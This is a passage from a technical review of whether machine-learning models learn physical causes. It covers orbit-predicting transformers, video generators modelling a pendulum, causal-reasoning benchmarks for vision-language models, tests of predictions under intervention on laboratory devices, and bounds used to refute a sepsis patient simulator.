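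*Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties* (2024) coupled learned schemes to CESM2, a full American climate model. One run started in February 2013 and failed in late July, and another stopped at the beginning of July. The main cause was ice that built up in the lower tropical stratosphere and altered radiative heating. The schemes that ran longest did not necessarily predict the most realistic heat flows, so stability and realism need separate tests.

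Coupled runs can succeed. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) reports a stable scheme. Kühbacher and colleagues cite several hybrid models, including the causal one, that have smaller systematic errors than the same climate model with its traditional formulas.

Clark and colleagues ran their best emulator for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs stayed stable, and the fourth was stable until year 506, when the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated and almost all the stratosphere's water disappeared within a year. The air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years, although the forcing had not changed. Neither the random data nor the energy constraint appears to have been the main cause.

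## Whether large pretrained models learn physical causes

Large pretrained models learn from broader data than a climate emulator, which learns one system for one purpose. They usually train by predicting the next item in a sequence or by reconstructing images and video, and people then adapt them to many tasks. Developers usually don't give them a causal graph or equations, but the models might still learn physical laws, because a single law can explain many observations.

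Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and cannonballs. A model trained on planets' positions could predict them extremely well without learning Newton's law.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The transformer learned to predict the bodies' next positions from their past ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

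To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they examined how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. Many functions fit a few examples equally well, so the network's predictions elsewhere show which functions it favours. Researchers call this preference the network's inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state, which determines their later motion. The test had four steps:

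1. Choose a simple function of the state and calculate its value for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune the network, which means training it further, to predict these values.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of examples, and compare the results with those of a simple model that receives the true state.

A network that relied on the state would give similar predictions for similar states. This one often gave different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

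They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true values for our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three did not include the distance. For the model with the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

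The variation between samples is weaker evidence than it looks. Vafa and colleagues describe applying one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, to all five samples. If no short formula fits that function well, the search can return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample.

The force also cannot be determined from most of these orbits. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to accelerate, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. Two planets can therefore follow the same orbit even if the force on one is ten times the force on the other. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the first test and supplying two true force values from each test orbit in the second. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The implied force was then proportional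 to m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, so the lack of information about mass does not explain the whole failure.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. When they fine-tuned a network trained on game moves to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Training to predict the next move does little to make a network represent anything that does not affect that prediction.

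Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this can corrupt the physics the network has learned. A poor result after fine-tuning may therefore understate how much physics the original network had learned.

### Three assumptions that change the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead examined the network's internal values using linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of those values can reproduce a given quantity. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a probe recovered the position coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Force depends on distance, so a network that represents positions inaccurately will have difficulty representing force.

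They then trained new transformers with three general assumptions built in:

| Assumption | Obstacle in an ordinary transformer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby positions are similar | It treats each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols | Use the coordinates as numbers |
| Small errors should not grow | Each prediction becomes an input to the next | Add noise to the past positions during training |
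| Only the recent past matters | It can use a long history of positions | Limit it to the last two positions |

Vafa and colleagues had also tried using the coordinates as numbers, but found that symbols worked better. With noise in training, Liu and colleagues found the opposite. These first two changes gave accurate predictions, but the network still represented ellipses better than forces. Limiting the history reversed this, as the R² of the probes shows:

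| Positions the network can use | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The number of past positions a network sees affects how it can predict the next one. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is at (0.980, −0.199) and then, 0.2 time units later, at (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), but gravity takes it to (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.04 is the gravitational acceleration, 1, times the square of the time step. Calculating this correction is a simple way to predict the third position from the first two, but a network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

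The two-position limit works because the modeller knows that only position and velocity vary. In Liu and colleagues' data, every star has the same mass. If the masses varied, a star twice as heavy would require a correction of 0.08 after the same two positions, and the network could not determine the star's mass from those positions. The probes also do not show how force depends on mass, which was part of the law that Vafa and colleagues tested.

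The studies found that a transformer can predict orbits very accurately without representing Newton's law. A probe shows that a network contains information about force, while fine-tuning tests whether the network uses this information in a new task. Applying the fine-tuning test to the two-position network would show whether it uses the force information that the probe detected.

Liu and colleagues also found that the network with the longer history predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents forces less well. This could matter after an intervention, such as a rocket pushing an asteroid into a new orbit. The asteroid's next two positions would reflect its new velocity, and the same force law would apply, but a network that fits one ellipse to the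 last 100 positions would mix points from before and after the push. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to generalise better to unfamiliar cases, but they tested only undisturbed orbits.

### Learning a pendulum's behaviour from video

Models trained without physical equations can still produce behaviour that obeys a physical law. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each generator had to produce the lamp's motion from a first frame and the ceiling's motion. The loss compared only the videos, with no penalty for violating a physical law.

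The tests covered three properties of a real pendulum. It swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency, it stays on a circular arc, and its period grows with the size of the swing. A hanging lamp that takes 2 seconds for a small swing takes about 2.15 seconds when released from 60°. All six generators reproduced the first property, and five reproduced all three. The change in period was subtle, accounting for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos.

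Li and colleagues also tested interventions by halving, replacing or stopping the shaking midway through a video. Wan, the generator with the most accurate motion overall, followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately. Four others followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest followed 27.

The video generator Hunyuan had learned how a pendulum behaves but could not infer a lamp's state from one image. When it received a single frame of a lamp at 60°, it produced a lamp that stayed frozen in place, which looked like a failure to model gravity. When it received two seconds of video ending in the same position, it produced a normal swing whose period depended correctly on the amplitude.

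These results are more encouraging than those of the orbit experiments, partly because the data are better for learning causes. The ceiling's motion varies from video to video and does not depend on the lamp, much like the treatment in a randomised experiment. The task is also easier in one respect, since Li and colleagues tested the kind of output the generators had learned to produce, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked for a new quantity. The success also depended on fine-tuning. Before it, none of the six generators produced a normal swing, although the input format was also new to them.

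### Causal questions about everyday scenes

Vision-language models answer questions about images and video in words. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, introduced a test for them called CausalPhys, with 3,062 questions in four areas:

- **Perception**, such as whether a container can hold an object
- **Anticipation**, such as where a collision will send something
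- **Intervention**, such as what would change if someone acted differently
- **Goal orientation**, such as which tool to use for a task

Experts drew a causal graph for each question. For a ball rolling into a cup, for example, the graph might have an arrow from the ball's speed to the collision and another from the collision to the cup's movement. The model explains its answer, and a second language model checks how many of the graph's entities and arrows the explanation includes. Eleven models answered between 34% and 59% of the questions correctly. The table shows the best open model and three commercial ones:

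| Model | Correct answers | Entities included | Causal relations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 59% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 68% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 66% | 28% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise objects but fail to connect them causally. The low accuracy suggests a real weakness, though the last column is harder to interpret because a correct but brief explanation also scores badly.

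Their training experiment illustrates the difficulty. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on 90% of the questions in three ways and tested it on the rest:

| Fine-tuning | Correct answers | Entities included | Causal relations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 60% | 21% |
| Answers only | 68% | 32% | 9% |
| Answers with ordinary explanations | 66% | 43% | 21% |
| Answers with explanations based on the causal graph | 71% | 60% | 26% |

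Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 14 points, while the score for causal relations fell by more than half. Tang and colleagues believe the model learned shortcuts, but it may instead have learned to write shorter explanations. Training on explanations based on the graph gave the best results, but accuracy was only 3 points higher than with answers alone, or about nine questions on a test set of roughly 300.

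A separate test, PhysBench, provides better evidence. The model trained on causal explanations scored 62.3%, up from 58.3% before fine-tuning, with the largest gain on questions about relationships. Tang and colleagues did not report PhysBench scores for the other two fine-tuned versions, so the gain may come from practice with physical questions in general.

The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models do much better on related questions. *FlowBench* (2026) tests models and people on positions and distances in scenes where something has moved. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of the questions about relative position and 86% of those about whether objects were within a given distance, compared with 87% and 71% for people. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison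 is only approximate.

### Misreading the scene or misunderstanding it

A model may give a wrong answer about a collision because it located the objects incorrectly, in which case it needs better vision, or because it represents collisions incorrectly, in which case it needs a better model of causes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models as errors of visual perception, mainly miscounting and misjudged positions, directions and paths. Extra reasoning did little to fix such errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, the share of task groups it solved reliably fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

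The 73% figure depends partly on the choice of questions, 58% of which include images. Kelly and colleagues included only eight questions on causal and counterfactual reasoning and 16 on everyday physics. Their results show that current models still misread simple pictures, but aren't enough to establish how well the models reason about causes.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) divides the errors more finely, attributing 53% of failures across 24 models to perception, 41% to inferring facts that the image does not show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Physical causes often fall into the second group. For example, a photograph of a stack of boxes shows their positions but not which boxes are heavy.

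Correcting a model's perception and checking whether its answer improves is more reliable than classifying its errors afterwards. *Lost in Perception* (2026) made this correction by giving models verified descriptions of the images in physics and geometry problems. The models then solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had previously failed, but not all, so both kinds of failure were present. The study tested only five models and none of the leading commercial ones. Giving Hunyuan the two seconds of video that made its lamp swing was the same kind of correction.

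### Calculating with a known law

Newton's law appears many times in language models' training data, so they do not need to infer it from orbits. They are now very good at calculating with laws that are already in the literature. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would take an expert in the subject about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. It solved 46 without web search. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) also reports that twelve models scored above 95% on calculations in quantum field theory.

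The strongest models can also work out the consequences of changed assumptions. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on problems that alter the theoretical conditions of published research. Without tools, the models solved 19% to 74% of these problems, compared with 49% to 68% of those based on the original results. But the problems state the new conditions, so the models have to calculate what follows from them and do not have to discover them from data.

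The only problem that no agent solved in Chandra and colleagues' test required working backwards from a curve to a differential equation that would produce it. This is weak evidence of a general inability, because it is only one problem and its solution relied on a loose reading of the wording.

A more basic difficulty with such problems is that a curve may not determine its equation. The curve x = e⁻ᵗ satisfies both dx/dt = −x and d²x/dt² = x. If someone holds x at 1 and then releases it, x falls to 0.37 after one time unit under the first equation but rises to 1.54 under the second. Running this experiment would show which equation is right, which no calculation from the original curve can do.

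Newer tests therefore let agents do experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent chooses the starting conditions of particles in a simulated world, observes their motion and tries to infer a hidden force law. The score depends on its predictions for new trajectories and on its explanation. The hidden laws differ from real ones, so an agent cannot succeed by recalling known laws. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, an agent that assumed Newton's law would predict the wrong orbits. In NewtonBench, which *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses to evaluate its method, agents must similarly discover altered laws in 12 areas of physics. These tests are much closer to causal discovery than even difficult calculations are.

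### Built-in physics, more data or a simulator

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, so a robot can use it to test a plan before carrying it out. Researchers disagree about how much physics to build into such models.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a model can generalise, and that a better architecture only helps the model approach this limit more efficiently. It considers internet video the only source that is currently large and varied enough. The video generators' success with pendulums supports the view that models can learn a physical law from data, and the models in *FlowBench* answer spatial questions well without special components for three-dimensional geometry. However, *FlowBench* notes that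 its results cannot show whether scale, data or something else is responsible.

Liu and colleagues' experiment counts against the claim about architecture. The length of the history determined whether the network mainly represented ellipses or forces, even though the orbits were the same.

The kind of variation in the data also matters more than the amount of data. People pouring a drink usually tilt a full bottle less than a nearly empty one. This keeps the flow steady and, as with the thermostat, can hide the effect of tilt on flow. A million more videos of careful pouring would not fix this, but a few of someone tilting bottles at random might. Similarly, the climate emulator benefited far more from randomly varied CO₂ than from a constraint on energy.

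The case for built-in physics is strongest for long predictions, where small errors can accumulate until the predicted state is impossible. Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) that purely data-driven methods do not guarantee physical consistency or causal understanding. *LaWM* (2026) learns the energies and forces in a scene from real video, then uses the resulting equation of motion to calculate each next state. This extends the idea behind Lagrangian networks for robot arms.

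Despite its emphasis on data, the roadmap also recommends physical structure, but it warns that an exact constraint based on a wrong assumption can bias a model more than a penalty would. It suggests applying physical laws only to the hidden variables that represent physical quantities, not directly to pixels, which also depend on lighting and camera movement. That is sensible, but it requires the model to recover those variables from images, which the methods tested on the light tunnel could not do reliably.

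A third option is to have a simulator compute the physics. A language model can write a program that solves the equations, run it and read the result, as the agents in Chandra and colleagues' test could. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with explicit scientific models, fits them numerically and tests their forecasts under new experimental conditions. People can inspect the equations in such a system and replace one to represent an intervention, which is much harder to do with a network's weights. Given how well current models calculate, this is probably the best choice when the equations are known and fast enough to solve.

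The simulator still needs the right equations, parameters and starting state. If a model estimates from an image that a 1-metre pendulum is 1.2 metres long, the simulator will return a period about 10% too long.

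## Testing whether the model predicts interventions

The most direct way to test a model's causal predictions is to intervene on the system and compare the results with them. The usual held-out data cannot replace this test because they come from the same conditions as the training data.

### A test procedure

1. **Hold out whole conditions and interventions.** List the actions that people will want to predict, and keep some of them out of the training data entirely. For a building, this could mean every day with the heater above 2,000 W, or a whole winter. Use other held-out conditions to choose the training settings, or the final score will partly reflect a lucky choice.
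2. **Measure the predicted effects as well as the prediction error.** The effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without the action.
3. **Check the physical law separately.** Report the violation in physical units, such as watts of missing heat.
4. **Compare four versions of the model:** one with neither addition, one with only the physics, one with only the causal method, and one with both. Train each from several random starts.

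The second step matters because prediction error and effect error can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a room is at 20 °C and an extra 500 W would bring it to 25 °C. Model A predicts 21 °C without the extra heat and 26 °C with it, while model B predicts 20 °C and 24.2 °C. Model B has the smaller average prediction error, 0.4 K compared with 1 K, but it underestimates the effect by 0.8 K, while model A gets it exactly right. The response gain that Lee and colleagues calculated for their robot arm also measures predicted effects. A model that always predicts no effect is a useful baseline, since some models that forecast well are barely better at predicting effects.

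The third step is separate because a model can pass either check and fail the other. With k at 120 W/K, the heated room's energy balanced on every recorded day, but the predicted effect of extra heat was wrong. A network could also predict the effect of 500 W correctly and still create a little energy at every step, which would add up over a long simulation. The energy-balance check should use measured flows where they exist, because a model that also predicts the flows can get them wrong and still balance the budget.

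### Why the comparison needs four versions

Suppose a modeller wants to predict the effect of an extra 1,500 W in the heated room. The modeller can add a physical constraint, the law of heat loss, and causal information from days when a coin toss decided whether the heater got an extra 500 W. These days replace ordinary ones in the training data, so every version of the model learns from the same amount of data.

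| Version | Predicted effect of 500 W (truth: 5 K) | Predicted effect of 1,500 W (truth: 15 K) | Error at 1,500 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 K | 0 K | 15 K |
| Physics only | 4.17 K | 12.5 K | 2.5 K |
| Causal method only | 5 K | 5 K, if the network's response levels off | 10 K |
| Both | 5 K | 15 K | 0 K |

The first version predicts no effect because the thermostat kept the temperature at 20 °C on every recorded day. The third version has no data above 500 W, so its prediction for 1,500 W could be almost anything.

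The physical constraints alone remove 12.5 K of the 15 K error that the combination removes, so a study that reported only the first and last rows would overstate the benefit of combining the two methods. That benefit is only the improvement over the better of the two single versions, here 2.5 K, and it counts only if it is larger than the variation between training runs. For the 500 W effect, the combination is no better than the causal method alone.

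How much each addition helps also depends on whether the other is present. The coin-toss days reduce the error at 1,500 W by 5 K without the law but by 2.5 K with it. If the law were wrong, adding it could make the causal version worse, and only a comparison of the last two rows would show this.

Few studies make all four comparisons. Clark and colleagues made them for their climate emulator, where the causal addition was random CO₂ levels and the physical one was energy conservation. Most of the improvement came from the random CO₂ data. Lee and colleagues' robot study did not test a version that differed only in leaving out the Lagrangian equations, so the contribution of the physics remained uncertain.

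### A wind tunnel with a known causal graph

Testing predictions about interventions on real equipment requires a system that people can manipulate and whose causal relationships they already know. *The Causal Chambers* describes two such devices, the light tunnel and a wind tunnel. In the wind tunnel, two fans push air through a chamber, a motorised hatch opens another outlet, and barometers measure the pressure inside, at the intake and outdoors. A microphone picks up sound from the fans and a speaker. A computer controls 21 variables, including sensor settings, and records 11 measurements.

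The computer can also adjust the fans continuously to hold the pressure constant. In this mode, the tunnel is a real version of the room with a thermostat, and researchers can use it to test whether a method works when a controller hides effects.

The chambers' builders drew the causal graph from their knowledge of the equipment and then tested each arrow with a randomised trial. To test whether a fan affects a barometer, for example, the computer does the following:

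1. It waits for a random time of up to a second.
2. It flips a virtual coin to choose between two settings that differ only in the fan's power.
3. It waits for the change to take effect and reads the barometer.
4. After many repetitions, it compares the distributions of the readings under the two settings.

Forty-one of the wind tunnel's 42 arrows had p-values below 0.00002, meaning that differences this large would almost never occur by chance. The arrow from the exhaust fan to the intake barometer had a p-value of 0.082. The builders ran that trial on a windy day in Zurich, when the outdoor pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the fan's effect was only a few pascals. A second, more sensitive test gave a p-value of 0.029, which is weak evidence after so many tests, so the main evidence for this arrow is knowledge of how the tunnel works.

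The trials support the arrows in the graph but do not rule out other arrows. The builders say weaker effects may exist, so a discovery algorithm could lose points for finding a real effect that the graph omits.

They used the graph to test PCMCI+, which extends the PC algorithm to time series. They gave it 10,000 measurements taken while the controls varied at random, the kind of data it was designed for. It missed most of the arrows and did about as well as random guessing. The test used partial correlations, which detect mainly linear relations, while pressure depends nonlinearly on fan power. A nonlinear test might have done better, so this is evidence against one common way of using the algorithm, not against time-series discovery in general.

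Prediction in the wind tunnel was also fragile. A neural network learned to infer the hatch's position from the pressure curve after a short burst from the intake fan. It failed when the barometer averaged eight readings per measurement instead of four. That change should make the measurements less noisy, but the network had not been trained on curves like these.

### Stable predictions from direct causes

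In the light tunnel, the builders compared several sets of predictors for the infrared reading of the first light sensor. They fitted a linear model for each set to 100 observations, then tested it after changing the lamp's colours, the exposure times of other measurements and the angle of a polariser.

The model that used only direct causes (the lamp's red, green and blue settings) was the most stable across these changes. Models that also used other light readings were more accurate under the training conditions, but their errors grew when an intervention affected those readings. For instance, if someone lengthens the exposure time of the visible-light measurement, that reading rises although the infrared light stays the same. A model that relies on that reading will wrongly predict more infrared light.

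This agrees with the theory of invariant prediction, although the experiment involved only one target and five sets of predictors. It also shows that stability has a drawback. An operator who only wants to detect a broken sensor, and never adjusts the others, would do better with all the readings. Predicting the effect of a new lamp setting requires the model with direct causes, because the other readings don't exist until the lamp has changed.

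### Finding the mechanism that changed

A fault changes a mechanism much as an intervention does, but nobody knows which mechanism changed. In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the light tunnel to test a method for tracing faults. The method takes a causal graph and two data sets, one normal and one faulty. For each variable, it trains one neural causal model on each data set, requiring the two models to share that variable's mechanism but allowing all other mechanisms to differ. If no such pair can reproduce both data sets, that variable's mechanism must have changed.

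They treated 52 of the tunnel's recorded interventions as faults. In a second test they removed the manipulated variable from the data. If the missing variable is the lamp's red setting, for example, everything that red light directly affects seems to have changed by itself, and the method has to find all of those variables. The table gives the share of cases in which it ranked exactly the right variables at the top:

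| Test | New method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated variable recorded | 88% | 100% |
| Manipulated variable hidden | 87% | 73% |
| Hidden, with several variables to find | 63% | 25% |

The abstract gives 84.6% for the second row, a difference of one case. When the data were complete, two existing causal methods scored 100% and 90%, better than the new one. On this device, the new method led only when the manipulated variable was hidden. The last row is less certain, because its percentages could come from as few as eight cases. The score also assumes that the user knows how many variables to look for.

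Goddard and Xiang (2026) address another problem on the same device in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. Ordinary invariant prediction fails when someone intervenes on the target itself. Their method requires only that some effects of the target respond to it in the same way everywhere.

Suppose the target is whether a green lamp is dim or bright, and a sensor reads 10 on average when it is dim and 30 when it is bright. In a new environment, where nobody has recorded the lamp's state, the sensor averages 25. If p is the share of bright cases, then

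25 = 30p + 10(1 − p)

so p is 0.75. The method does this separately for each combination of the other predictors, which gives a probability for each case. With more than two classes, it needs more sensors that respond to the classes in different ways.

In the light tunnel, Goddard and Xiang divided the green brightness into three levels and used three environments, in which it was mostly low, mostly medium or mostly high. They trained on two and tested on the third. Ordinary logistic regression and neural networks averaged at most about 50% accuracy in the low and high environments and 25% in the medium one, where guessing would give about 33%. The new method was more accurate than every alternative in all three environments. In simulations with two classes, it reached about 95%, while the alternatives stayed near 50% or below.

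The comparison favours the new method because, unlike the alternatives, it uses unlabelled sensor readings from the test environment. Methods designed for changes in class frequencies can also use such readings, and comparing against them would have been a stronger test.

Neither study adds physics to its causal method. The chambers would suit the four-way comparison well, because their builders also provide physical models of the fans, air pressure and camera at several levels of detail.

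### When experiments are impossible

Doctors cannot assign harmful treatments at random to critically ill patients, so researchers have to test simulators of such patients against records of treatments that doctors chose. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) ask what such records can establish about a digital twin, a simulator that predicts how a particular real system or patient will respond to actions. They call a twin correct if, for every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have from the same starting state.

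Records of chosen treatments cannot establish that a model predicts interventions correctly. They contain no outcomes under treatment for people who went untreated, and those people may differ from the treated in ways that nobody recorded. Two worlds can therefore produce identical records even if treatment would have affected the untreated differently in each. A simulator that is right about one world would then be wrong about the other, and even unlimited records would not show which world we are in. The problem disappears if treatment was assigned at random, or if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

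The same records can still refute a simulator. Suppose an outcome always lies between 0 and 1, 30% of patients received a treatment, and their average outcome was 0.8. Let m be the unknown average that the other 70% would have had with the treatment. The average if everyone were treated is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × m = 0.24 + 0.7m

Since m lies between 0 and 1, this average lies between 0.24 and 0.94. A simulator that predicts 0.97 is wrong, because m would have to be 1.04. A prediction of 0.5 requires m to be 0.37, which is possible, so the data do not refute it. They do not confirm it either, because every other value in the range is also possible.

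The economist Charles Manski published this kind of bound in 1990. Its width is the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, here 0.7, and more records of the same kind do not reduce it. The equivalent range for the treatment's average effect is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions no one can tell from such records whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

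Physical knowledge can narrow the range. If a known law implied that no treated patient's outcome could fall below 0.4, m would be at least 0.4 and the average at least 0.52. The same records would then rule out the prediction of 0.5. Combining the law with the bound is useful because the law limits the outcomes that nobody observed, and the bound holds whatever unrecorded reasons the doctors had for their choices.

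### Bounds for a sequence of treatments

The bounds quickly become uninformative for sequences, because few patients receive exactly the sequence in question. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by looking at subgroups defined by how patients respond along the way.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 patients receive a first dose, and 30 of those 90 then have low blood pressure. Of the 30 with low blood pressure, 27 receive a second dose, as do 3 of the other 60. Thus 30 of the 100 patients receive both doses, so the ordinary bound covers 70% of the possible range.

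The bound can also be calculated for only the patients who would have low blood pressure after the first dose. This group includes the 30 known cases and might include the 10 patients who skipped the first dose, so the calculation has to keep them too. Of these 40 patients, 27 followed the whole sequence, so the new bound covers only 32.5% of the range. Cornish and colleagues prove that this bound is valid for the subgroup and that no narrower one is possible without more assumptions.

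### A simulator of patients with sepsis

They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The real data came from 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the intensive care records of a Boston hospital. The study covered the first four hours of care and two treatments, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

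They used 5% of the patients to choose which predictions to test and the rest to test them. They cut off each quantity at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the patients' values, because blood concentrations have no natural limits like 0 and 1, and then compared averages of the cut-off values. They ran 1,442 tests on 14 quantities, with a correction that kept the chance of any false rejection below 5%.

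The tests refuted at least one prediction for 10 of the 14 quantities. The table shows the number of rejections for some of them:

| Quantity | Subgroup bounds | Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
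| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |

The subgroup bounds found more errors overall, though Manski's bounds rejected a larger share of the predictions for skin temperature. Pulse consistently predicted values that were too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose, so its developers know where to look. A rejection applies to Pulse as Cornish and colleagues set it up, including how they entered each patient's condition and doses. Pulse's predictions for the four quantities without rejections may also be wrong.

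They also show why comparing a simulator's output directly with the patients who received the treatment is misleading. For bicarbonate in the blood, the bound refuted the simulator in one case where the simulated and observed averages were close, but not in another where they were further apart. This can happen because the bound's width depends on how many patients followed the treatment. If 95% of patients in the earlier example had received the treatment, with an average outcome of 0.8, the range would be 0.76 to 0.81. A prediction of 0.85 would then be wrong, although it is much closer to 0.8 than the earlier prediction of 0.5, which was not refuted.

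The method assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. Cornish and colleagues also chose the subgroups by an improvised procedure, and better-chosen subgroups might expose more errors.

### What agreement with observed outcomes leaves open

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, is more optimistic about building confidence in a simulator. The framework compares simulated and real outcomes, first for treated people and then for untreated people. Trusting the simulator's answer for the treatment a person did not receive also requires assuming that its accuracy carries over from one treatment to the other. Laudy considers this plausible for two doses of the same drug but doubtful for a drug and an operation. Laudy also recommends comparing the simulated average effect with the result of a randomised trial, if one exists.

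The first two comparisons are weaker than Laudy suggests when doctors act on unrecorded information. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and their impression is not in the data. A simulator could reproduce the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients perfectly, for every recorded type of patient, and still predict that a helpful drug is harmful. Only the comparison with a trial would reveal the mistake.

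Laudy stresses that even a perfect trial doesn't test claims about individuals. If half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may affect nobody, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill and prevent all the others from recovering. A simulator could therefore predict both recovery rates correctly and still be wrong about every patient. Physics can sometimes determine the effect in an individual case, as in the heated room, where the heat balance gave the sun's contribution on a particular day.

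### The dispute over synthetic tests

Many tests of causal methods use synthetic data generated from a causal model that the researchers wrote. *Position* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are essential because only synthetic data contain the true answer to every causal question, including counterfactuals, which nobody can observe. Synthetic data also let researchers change one feature at a time, such as the amount of noise or the strength of a hidden confounder.

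One of their experiments shows the benefit, because it revealed errors that no real data set could have. They trained a neural method for counterfactuals on two causal models that produce identical observations but different counterfactuals. Theory already implied that the method could not distinguish the two models. In the experiment, it always settled on the same one, and so made large errors whenever the other was true.

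Critics object that researchers often design synthetic tests to suit their own methods, that the causal models are too simple, and that nobody can simulate a complication they have not thought of. Poinsot and colleagues accept all three points and respond that researchers should describe exactly how they generated the data and test each method on data that violate its assumptions as well as data that satisfy them.

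A common compromise is to fit a generative model to real data and use it to produce realistic data with a known effect. Poinsot and colleagues found that this can be unreliable. RealCause, a popular generator, had a published error of 0.17 on a data set with a true average effect of 4.02. When they retrained it on the same data from 20 random starts, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Across 100 versions of the data set, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. A causal method that ranked best in one run could rank among the worst in another.

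Results from the chambers support the critics. The chambers' builders ran a symbolic regression program on data from the light tunnel to find the formula that relates brightness to the polarisers' angles. Five runs returned different formulas, which all fit the data similarly. On synthetic data that followed Malus' law with simple random noise, the same program found the correct formula every time. The synthetic test therefore gave too favourable an impression of the program, much as noise-free images did of one of the representation-learning methods.

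Poinsot and colleagues agree that synthetic tests are not enough, and the chambers' builders describe their devices as a complement to simulations, so the two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. There is a stronger argument for running synthetic tests first, because a method that fails when all its assumptions hold is not worth trying on a machine. Breaking the assumptions one at a time then shows which of them matter. Success on synthetic tests is little evidence that the assumptions hold in a real system, which can only be tested with measurements from such a system. These measurements are scarce in physics, since most real data sets for causal methods come from biology and the social sciences.
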